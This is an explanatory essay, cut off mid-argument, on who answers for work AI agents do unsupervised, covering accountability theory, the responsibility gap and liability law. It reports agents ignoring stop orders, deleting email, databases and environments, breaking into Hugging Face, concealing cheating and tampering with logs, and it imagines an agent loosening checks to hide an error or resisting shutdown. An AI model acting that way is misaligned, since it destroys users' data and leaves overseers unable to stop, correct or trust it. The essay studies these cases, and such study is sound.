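# Accountability for work an AI agent did unwatched, and the records that support it

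## What changes when nobody watches the agent work

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps, with tools that can change things outside the system. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and an office agent sends messages, fills in forms or moves bookings. The supervisor is the person who gives the agent its task, or whose job is to oversee it, whether or not they watch it work. The deploying organisation is the company or public body that puts the agent to use and gives it access to systems. The developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent product.

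Agents now work on tasks while the supervisor sleeps, sits in meetings or looks after other agents. If a job goes wrong, the person who has to explain it usually did not see it happen. Accountability for unwatched work concerns who must give the explanation, to whom, and what records they need to do so.

### From the task to the report

A language model on its own only produces output. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, enforces permissions and writes the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) treats the harness as the place where an organisation's rules either take effect or turn out to be missing when the agent acts.

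Suppose a supervisor asks a coding agent, at the end of the day, to find out why a test fails and fix it. The harness passes the request to the model with any standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The harness checks the proposal against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or holds it at a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person or a rule allows it to continue. If the action runs, the harness logs the action and its result and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message, which the supervisor reads in the morning as the report.

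Many of these steps only read something. State-changing actions, such as making a payment, deleting data or sending a message, matter most for accountability because they alter something outside the agent. A supervisor at the screen can stop such an action before it runs. Once she leaves, only the rules already in the harness and any automated monitor can stop it. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox, in which the agent becomes more useful as people inspect it less, but accountability then depends more on the mechanisms that replace their inspection.

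Telling an agent to ask before acting does not guarantee that it will. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk without waiting for her approval. According to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026), she sent it instant messages ordering it to stop, but she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

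### Why absence is now normal

Much of an agent's value comes from leaving it alone, since approving every step takes attention and interrupts long tasks. The security firm Snyk, quoted by Krebs on Security, describes engineers whose agents fix tests and propose code changes while the engineers are away from their desks. In *Agent Security RFI*, a submission from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers write that earlier agents finished quickly and people stayed meaningfully involved, but agents increasingly work on their own for long periods.

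The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists that length as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

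These figures are in human working hours, so an agent may finish a 16-hour task much sooner, and an agent with a stream of small chores could run all week. The measure indicates how large a job people can plausibly hand over, not how long they will be away. It is also noisy. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges. Unlike the work of an agent in a shared inbox, a computer can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, and few require care with a limited resource.

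A supervisor who hands an agent tasks at METR's 50% horizon should expect about half of them to fail. METR's horizons for 80% success are much shorter. An agent's ability to attempt a long task therefore gives the supervisor little reason to accept the result unchecked.

Speed and volume keep people from watching even when they would like to. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and METR published his statement as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). He warned that the speed and volume of agent activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Painter also said that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Work that no person watches may therefore still have an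 automated monitor.

Painter's main example was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them took part in the break-in, and roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a person would need over 190 hours to review those messages and files. The law firm Katten's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

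A supervisor with just five agents, far fewer than the ten thousand in a developer's test, faces 1,800 steps an hour if each agent takes a step every ten seconds. According to the newsletter Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, agents inside AI companies often hold permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knows of no company that imposes strict requirements for human oversight of their actions.

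### Work, authority, accountability and liability

In a hypothetical case, a travel company's agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket at three in the morning. The agent did the work, in that its tool call changed the booking. An operations manager had authority over the work, meaning the right to decide what the agent may do and to stop it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The manager may owe that duty to her director, and the company may owe it to the passenger. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or face punishment for harm, and a court might place it on the company or perhaps on the developer.

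When somebody watches and approves each step, the first two are nearly the same, because a manager who clicks "yes" on the cancellation has practically cancelled the ticket herself. When she isn't watching, they differ, and people tend to settle one question with the answer to another. The most common mistake is probably to treat access as authority. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an agent's credentials determine what it can technically do, not what the task permits. An instruction to "update the project" does not authorise the agent to edit a colleague's record, even if a single sign-on gives it access. A supervisor can also be unable to use her authority, as when Yue still had the right to stop her agent but had no way to do so from where she was.

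Accountability and liability can also exist separately. An employer may pay for the damage while the manager has to explain herself and loses her job. Strict liability requires a party to pay without proof of fault, so a claimant could win compensation even if nobody has justified what the agent did. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified beside Painter, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, Liu reports. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, plans a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Either rule would settle who pays, but the passenger might still not learn why her ticket disappeared.

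### An actor and a forum

The definition of accountability above follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and this obligation may be formal, informal or self-imposed. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

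Account-giving usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did, the forum questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and the forum judges. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because an ombudsman often cannot punish but can still be very effective in securing redress.

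With an unwatched agent, one person can be both forum and actor. The operations manager is the forum when the employee who configured the agent answers to her, and an actor when she answers to her own director. Whether the agent itself could be an actor in this sense depends on one's theory of responsibility.

Bovens distinguishes accountability, in which an actor explains their conduct after the fact, from control, which includes every means of directing conduct, many of them used beforehand or in the moment. A supervisor who doesn't watch the agent work loses one means of control, the chance to interrupt, but the duty to account remains. Similarly, a minister answers to parliament for the work of civil servants without having watched them do it.

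A log therefore cannot provide accountability alone. Suppose the travel company's log shows that at 03:04 the agent sent a cancellation request and the booking system confirmed it. That serves the informing stage. The passenger will naturally ask why the agent treated her booking as part of its task, and the log may not record the reason. Even if it does, somebody still has to defend the instruction or permission that allowed the cancellation, hear the passenger's objection and bear the consequences. Bovens makes the same argument about transparency, which may give a forum the information it needs but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Shi and DiFranzo apply his account to agents and conclude that a log may be evidence in the accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself.

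In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation. A company that calls its agents accountable because it logs everything is using the word as praise.

Published work on agents describes evidence of what they did far more often than ways to limit, correct or challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical, security and governance sources. Monitoring or traces were clearly described in 37. Only 17 were clear about the limits of the agent's authority, 6 about where checkpoints fell, 2 about recovery from a wrong action and 1 about how a person could challenge one. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, one person did the primary coding, and the systems may have unpublished controls.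 The counts therefore describe what an outsider can see and cannot establish how common such controls are.

The log is still necessary. A supervisor who watched the agent work can answer partly from memory, but one who was asleep has only the log and whatever traces the agent left in other systems. She also can't assume that the log is intact. Liu reports that, according to Painter's testimony, the agents in the OpenAI evaluation spent days trying to conceal their cheating and attempted to interfere with logs.

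### The activity log and the operating picture

The activity log is the retained, time-ordered record of the agent's instructions, tool calls, results, approvals and errors. It is like the patients' charts on a hospital ward, where nurses record each dose and temperature at the time. Nobody normally reads all the charts from end to end. They are kept so that a doctor, or much later an investigator, can find out what happened at a given hour, and an entry that looked trivial when a nurse made it may turn out to be the one that matters.

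The operating picture is an account of what was asked, what has changed, what is unfinished or unverified, and what can still be reversed, with enough detail to judge the result. On a hospital ward, the briefing at shift change provides this. The outgoing nurse tells her colleague that the patient in bed four started a new drug at two, that the blood result has not come back, and that the doctor wants a call if the patient's blood pressure drops. Her colleague can act on that within a minute, and can check the charts if something sounds wrong. An agent's closing message often has to serve as this briefing, and it may do so badly. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a concise result can hide when the decisive action occurred in a long run, and that the system that acted may also have written the explanation. A supervisor returning to the work needs something close to what researchers who study pilots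 and plant operators call situation awareness.

### Before, during, on return and after a failure

According to Shi and DiFranzo, checking moves to other moments when the supervisor leaves. Before the supervisor leaves, someone has to decide what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. The travel company, for example, has to decide whether the agent may ever cancel tickets without a person's approval. While the supervisor is away, the harness has to keep enough evidence for a person or a monitor to notice that the work has gone off course, and there has to be a working way to stop it.

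When the supervisor returns, she judges the result and repairs what she can. She may be able to undo a mistaken file change in seconds, but a cancelled reservation may require compensation because nobody can restore the seat. After a failure, the organisation has to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened and give the people affected a way to challenge it. This last stage is hardest for people who never delegated anything, such as a passenger who may know only that her booking is gone. Unless the company tells her that an agent cancelled it and gives her a reference for that action, she has no obvious way to start a complaint.

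## Who answers for the work: the main views

Suppose the passenger does learn that an agent cancelled her ticket, and asks who answers for it. The operations manager says she was asleep and never told the agent to touch that booking. The company blames the manager for wording the task badly, or the developer for selling it an unreliable product. The developer replies that it warned customers about mistakes, and that the company chose to let the agent cancel tickets without approval. Each excuse may be partly true, but if the passenger accepts them all, she has nobody to hold accountable.

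The manager, the company and the developer could each plausibly be held accountable for work an AI agent did unwatched. Some writers hold that several parties share accountability, and others that nobody fully deserves the blame. These views conflict less than they appear to, because the duty to explain, the blame and the cost of repair can fall on different parties.

### The supervisor who set the task

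The supervisor chose the task, worded the instruction and decided to leave. Without her, the agent would have done nothing to the bookings. If absence excused her, careless managers could escape blame by not watching, and only the conscientious ones who stayed would answer for the mistakes they missed.

This view also fits the usual rule for machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes that rule: someone who operates a machine as the manufacturer specified accepts responsibility for the consequences, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is. The operating manual transfers control to the operator because it tells them what to expect.

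A supervisor cannot learn from any manual what an agent will do with an instruction like "clear up tomorrow's double bookings". She can fairly answer for what she does know before she leaves, such as how clear the instruction is, whether the agent can take irreversible actions, and how it has done on similar work. It is harder to blame her if her employer set the permissions and told her to run twenty agents at once.

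### The organisation that granted the authority

An employee can only pass on authority that her employer gave her. The deploying organisation picks the agent, connects it to the booking system, decides which actions need approval and takes the savings. It can also compensate a passenger, which a salaried manager often can't.

In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, argues that a business that lets an agent into its systems must answer for how it uses the agent, and cannot simply blame the supplier for a bad result. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another business software company, says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She holds that the executive who approved the agent's role answers for the design of that role, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only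 for the decision she was really able to make. Software companies benefit from a rule that makes the customer responsible, but Wilczek's distinction is still sound.

Holding the company responsible may not produce a person who can explain what the agent did. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a remedy for military robots. Someone of high standing agrees in advance, as a condition of holding office, to answer for whatever the machine does, even if nothing else links that person to its actions. An executive could make the same agreement before an agent starts work, and the passenger would then have somebody to question. Whether the executive would deserve blame is less clear, because agreeing to answer for an act is different from committing it.

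### The developer who shaped the behaviour

A customer can write instructions for an agent, but the developer trained the model and influenced how readily it stops to ask before doing something destructive. The developer also has test results that customers never see, and it can correct a fault for every customer at once.

Jer Crane, founder of the software startup PocketOS, has made this case from experience. Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a credential problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the recent backups. Crane said he had used the best model on sale and configured explicit safety rules, and that the agent deleted the data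 anyway.

His own account also includes causes outside the model. The agent had found an access token with blanket authority that nobody at PocketOS knew existed, and the cloud provider, Railway, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway later restored the data. The developer might also cite Sparrow (2007), who argues in *Killer robots*, a paper on autonomous weapons, that if the makers have told buyers a system may attack the wrong target, the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. But a warning can shift responsibility only if the buyer can act on it. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would not have led PocketOS to the token.

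Sometimes the developer is also the deploying organisation, as OpenAI was in the break-in at Hugging Face. No person directed each step, but DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals of cyber tasks and relied on containment that failed. He therefore objects to the phrase "went rogue". On the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing the objective it started with, and the people who set up the evaluation had made the decisions that needed explaining.

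### When several parties share the burden

At PocketOS, the data would probably have survived if the agent had asked first, if the token had allowed less access, or if Railway had required confirmation. It seems arbitrary to blame only one of these failures.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two people each leave a gate unlocked and a child gets through both, neither is less to blame because of the other's mistake. Compensation, however, has a fixed total, since the passenger needs only one refund. This is one reason to settle blame and payment separately.

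Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies already know how to share responsibility in this way, and that the military chain of command can settle who answers for an autonomous weapon. The travel company has a hierarchy too, but the developer and the cloud provider are outside it, and no superior can hold all of them to account. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a result that an outsider cannot find one who will answer for it.

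### The responsibility gap

Matthias reached a more troubling conclusion, that nobody at any level of the hierarchy can fairly answer for some machines. His argument has four steps.

1. A person is responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts surrounding it and could freely choose among alternatives. She needs both knowledge and control.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, so their behaviour depends on what they have met since they left the factory.
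3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control a particular action.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for it, and a responsibility gap opens.

He illustrates this with a vehicle on Mars. A technician steers it by radio from Earth, with a 20-minute delay, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own video which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

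Matthias also writes that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", and that the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. He was writing about designers, but an absent supervisor is in the same position. At 03:04 the operations manager was asleep, so she didn't know that the agent was about to cancel a ticket and could not have stopped it.

Sparrow reaches a similar result by elimination. He imagines an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and asks whom to try for it. Unless the programmers were negligent, he argues, it is unfair to blame them for choices they could neither predict nor control, just as it is unfair to blame parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and remains responsible if it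 does. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

Sparrow also does not think that human approval removes the problem. A pilot who approves every strike may still depend on a computer that has misidentified a friendly aircraft as hostile.

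### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

The last candidate Sparrow considers is the machine itself. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as someone who can properly be praised or blamed, and so rewarded or punished. People could damage a robot, lock it up or dock its wages, but on the theories of punishment that Sparrow finds most plausible, none of this would punish it unless it suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us as a person's does, so that we would owe the machine something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and Sparrow saw no prospect of one in the foreseeable future. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes his treatment of punishment, so philosophers have not settled the point.

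DeBardeleben avoids the question of suffering and focuses on what the decision-maker can lose. A human operator knows while she is deciding that she may lose her job or professional licence over a bad decision. Engineers may retrain an agent or withdraw its access after a failure, but the agent does not act under the threat of losing anything. This is true even of an agent that predicts consequences well. DeBardeleben imagines one that must rescue a failed physics simulation and correctly predicts that looser tolerances will hide the error. It may loosen them anyway if its objective is to finish the run.

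Developers could try to give agents a lasting interest in their own survival or reputation. DeBardeleben doubts this would help, because such an agent might hide its defects or resist shutdown to keep its authority.

An agent can produce text that reads like an account of its actions. When Crane questioned his agent, it replied that it had guessed when it should have checked, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Landymore warns that this self-diagnosis is not wholly reliable. Even if it was accurate, the agent had nothing at stake in the answer and could not compensate anyone. PocketOS could use the text to help investigate, but someone else had to answer to the company's customers.

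### Is there really a gap?

Unlike the Mars technician, who did not choose the sandstorm, the absent supervisor chose to go to bed. If it was careless to leave the agent able to cancel tickets, she had both knowledge and control when she did so, and what happened at 03:04 was the result.

In a partial reply, Matthias notes that a manufacturer may know how a system behaves statistically, for instance that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, but says that this gives no guarantee against errors and so does not settle responsibility. That conclusion seems hasty, because we routinely judge people for the risks they take, including risks they know only as rates. For example, we blame a driver for setting out with worn brakes, even though she does not know at which junction they will fail.

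Matthias's explanation of why machines are unpredictable also needs updating, because most current agents do not retrain their models as they work. They are hard to predict mainly because their behaviour depends on the instructions, files and web pages they read. Matthias also assumed that society could not do without learning machines, which left it to choose between giving them up and living with the responsibility gap. Organisations have other options, such as letting an agent draft a cancellation and leaving a person to send it.

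Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers weakens the case for a complete responsibility gap. Children in combat make real choices, their commanders do not fully control them, and they cannot bear full moral responsibility. He uses this to show how a killing can be nobody's responsibility. Yet we blame the commander for sending children to fight at all. Someone who gives an agent a dangerous task may similarly deserve blame for delegating it, even if nobody deserves blame for the agent's particular action.

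These replies narrow the gap considerably but do not close it. A careful supervisor who set sensible limits may still find that the agent has caused a kind of harm nobody had reason to expect. In that case, as in other accidents, the conditions for blame are probably not met.

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the literature into people who doubt that such gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern and people who think they matter. Tigard is in the first group. He argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technological entities. His argument has some merit, because people respond to wrongdoing in many ways besides blame. They demand reasons, correct each other and withdraw trust, and a company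 can at least correct an agent or withdraw its permissions. But correcting the agent does not give the passenger the justification she wants from someone who owes her one.

Two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, argued in 2021 that the debate had treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps.

- In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm. This is the problem Matthias described.
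- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why, because a system they do not understand did part of it.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain to citizens or a public forum how they reached a decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, people who build or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm beforehand.

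The division is useful because an organisation can close some gaps while others stay open. The travel company might find no one who deserves blame for the cancellation, but still be able to tell the passenger what happened and why it trusted the agent with bookings. A public agency that used the agent to cancel someone's benefits would have a stronger duty to explain, because citizens cannot switch to another provider. Tigard's optimism is most convincing for the gaps that people can close by changing how they work, and least convincing for culpability.

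Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that too many people are responsible. He separates blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those affected. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. In his main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, we would think him callous. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took, although his answer may be short and he may deserve no blame.

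With a self-driving lorry, Kiener finds many people who might owe such an answer, including the software engineers, the testers, the compliance staff, the designers of the warning display and the users. The difficulty is then how to deal with so many. He admits that his argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof, and other philosophers deny that the faultless driver is answerable at all. A driver also meets the causal condition more easily than a manager whose agent did something quite unexpected, since the manager may say that she did not cause it in the relevant sense. Still, she set the agent to work on other people's bookings, and it would be strange if she owed the passenger only sympathy.

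### The moral crumple zone and the Amazon outage

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame wrongly falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

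An absent supervisor could easily end up in this position because her name is on the task, and so could a reviewer. Wilczek describes employees who click through a long queue of unexplained recommendations and are then blamed for decisions the system had effectively already made.

Amazon blamed user error, not AI, for an outage in December 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. A system that Amazon Web Services customers use to examine their costs went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

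In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. That detail therefore rests on anonymous sources. The earlier outage is also in dispute. Amazon called the report of a second event at its cloud business false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company.

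Amazon may be right about the immediate cause. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An engineer who knowingly let the agent run unchecked on a live system had far more control than the operators Elish had in mind.

However, "user error" does not explain why the engineer had those permissions. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same access. The engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking adoption closely. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon would have had little reason to change the rule for everybody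 if one engineer's carelessness had been the whole explanation.

The case therefore partly fits Elish's description. The phrase "user error" draws attention to an individual and away from a product that Amazon also sells to customers. But neither Amazon nor the Financial Times named the engineer or reported a punishment, and the engineer may well have made a real mistake. Even so, Amazon was responsible for more than the phrase suggests.

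Amazon came closer to saying so in March, after outages on its shopping site, when it said that its own systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting. The deletion may have been a correction, but an outsider cannot tell without both versions and the reason for the change.

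### Absent commanders and supervising lawyers

People answered for subordinates they could not see long before there were AI agents. One of the best-known standards is the military one in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under it, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish them, or to refer them for investigation.

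The law takes distance into account, though being elsewhere is not in itself a defence. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They did so partly because the trial judges had given too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander.

"Should have known" is a demanding standard for someone who was away. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test, under which a commander could be held responsible only if he had information available that put him on notice. A supervisor who ignored a page of alerts would be responsible under both tests. One who had arranged to receive no alerts might escape responsibility under the narrower test, which would give supervisors a reason to stay ignorant. "Should have known" is the better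 model for unwatched agents because under it absent supervisors are expected to arrange to be informed.

Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states use as a template, sets out lawyers' responsibilities for assistants who are not lawyers. A firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep assistants' conduct compatible with the lawyers' professional duties, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that it is. A lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she ordered it or knowingly ratified it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if she learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the damage and failed to act. The association extended these supervisory duties to generative AI tools in a 2024 opinion.

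The rule holds the lawyer responsible for what she arranged beforehand and what she did once she knew what her assistant had done, but it does not require her to sit beside him. If the operations manager reads at eight that the agent has cancelled a ticket for a noon flight, she has four hours to find the passenger another seat. If she does nothing, she is at fault for that, however unpredictable the agent was when it cancelled the ticket at three.

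Both comparisons have limits. Command responsibility concerns grave crimes, but a supervisor can deserve criticism for much less. Soldiers and paralegals have training, can refuse an improper order and can lose their positions. Their superior's responsibility is added to theirs. An agent bears no responsibility, so its supervisor and her organisation have less reason to rely on its good conduct and more reason to limit what it can do.

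The table shows how these arguments apply to an ordinary case such as the cancelled ticket. The answers concern moral responsibility, and a court may assign the cost to someone else.

| Party | What it must explain | When it may deserve blame | What it must repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Her instruction, her precautions and what she did on return | She took an unreasonable risk, ignored warnings or failed to act once she knew | Whatever she can still reverse or limit, usually at her employer's expense |
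| Deploying organisation | Why it used an agent for this work, what authority it granted and how it arranged supervision | It gave the agent needless access, skipped a sensible approval step or gave the supervisor more than she could oversee | The passenger's loss, and the rules that allowed it |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the agent, and which failures it knew about | It neglected a known fault or gave warnings too vague to act on | The fault in the product, and a share of the loss if that fault contributed |
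| AI agent | Nothing in its own right, though its output may be evidence | Never, for current systems | Nothing in its own right, though it may carry out a repair that a person orders |

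## Who is liable, and which records the law requires

What must be proved in court depends on the kind of case. A claim for breach of contract usually requires no proof of fault, a negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, and most computer crimes require proof of intent or knowledge. An activity log may therefore be decisive in one kind of case and hardly matter in another.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. US courts apply rules written for people, machines and ordinary software. The European Union has newer rules on AI and defective software, but the most relevant ones do not apply until December 2026 or later.

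### Why "the AI did it" is a weak defence

American law gives little support to a company that blames its AI agent as if the agent were a separate person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that judges often follow but that does not bind them, defines an agent as a person who acts on someone's behalf and under their control. A computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that a company therefore cannot claim its software was on a "frolic of its own", as an employer sometimes can when an employee abandons work for private business.

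The Restatement's commentary adds that even if a malfunction is unexpected, the user is in the same legal position as if any other instrument had failed.

However, this rule also makes it harder for the injured person to get compensation. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, but nobody is automatically liable when a tool fails. If a crane drops its load, the injured person normally has to show that someone was careless or that the crane was defective. A person harmed by an AI agent is in a similar position, but may be able to show that the supervisor was careless in leaving the agent unwatched. The supervisor's employer would then be liable for that carelessness.

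Liability is simpler for contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under West Virginia's version, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*). If the travel company's agent books forty hotel rooms overnight by mistake, the company probably owes the hotel for all of them.

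The section on error offers little help to a company whose own program made the mistake. It lets an individual undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. The company has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually requires proof that the other side knew about the mistake.

Proving what the other side knew is difficult when nobody was watching. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that B2C2's software had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Nobody at B2C2 had known of the trades as they happened, so the court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won. Because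 an AI agent, unlike B2C2's software, can produce different outputs from the same input, a court might instead have to ask what the supervisor knew when she wrote the instruction.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. He kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars.

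The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that changed anything. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. That seems likely, because it is harder for a company to argue that a program is a separate party after giving it the power to cancel bookings.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that another party was at fault. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the statute does not change federal criminal law.

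In California, a defendant can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent decided to act by itself, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do what it did. The difference may be hard to apply, because defendants will present the first argument as the second. A defendant's own records of earlier errors may be the best evidence against it.

### What a reasonable supervisor would have done

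The passenger has a contract with the travel company and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Negligence matters more to people without a contract, such as a stranger whose files the agent deleted from a shared server. The stranger would have to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm that the law compensates. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so he could lose even if the supervisor was careless.

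Courts have not settled what reasonable care means for someone who leaves an AI agent working alone. An old shipping case is surprisingly close. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge in New York Harbor broke loose and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. He had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand did not say that somebody must always be aboard. He compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

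B < P × L.

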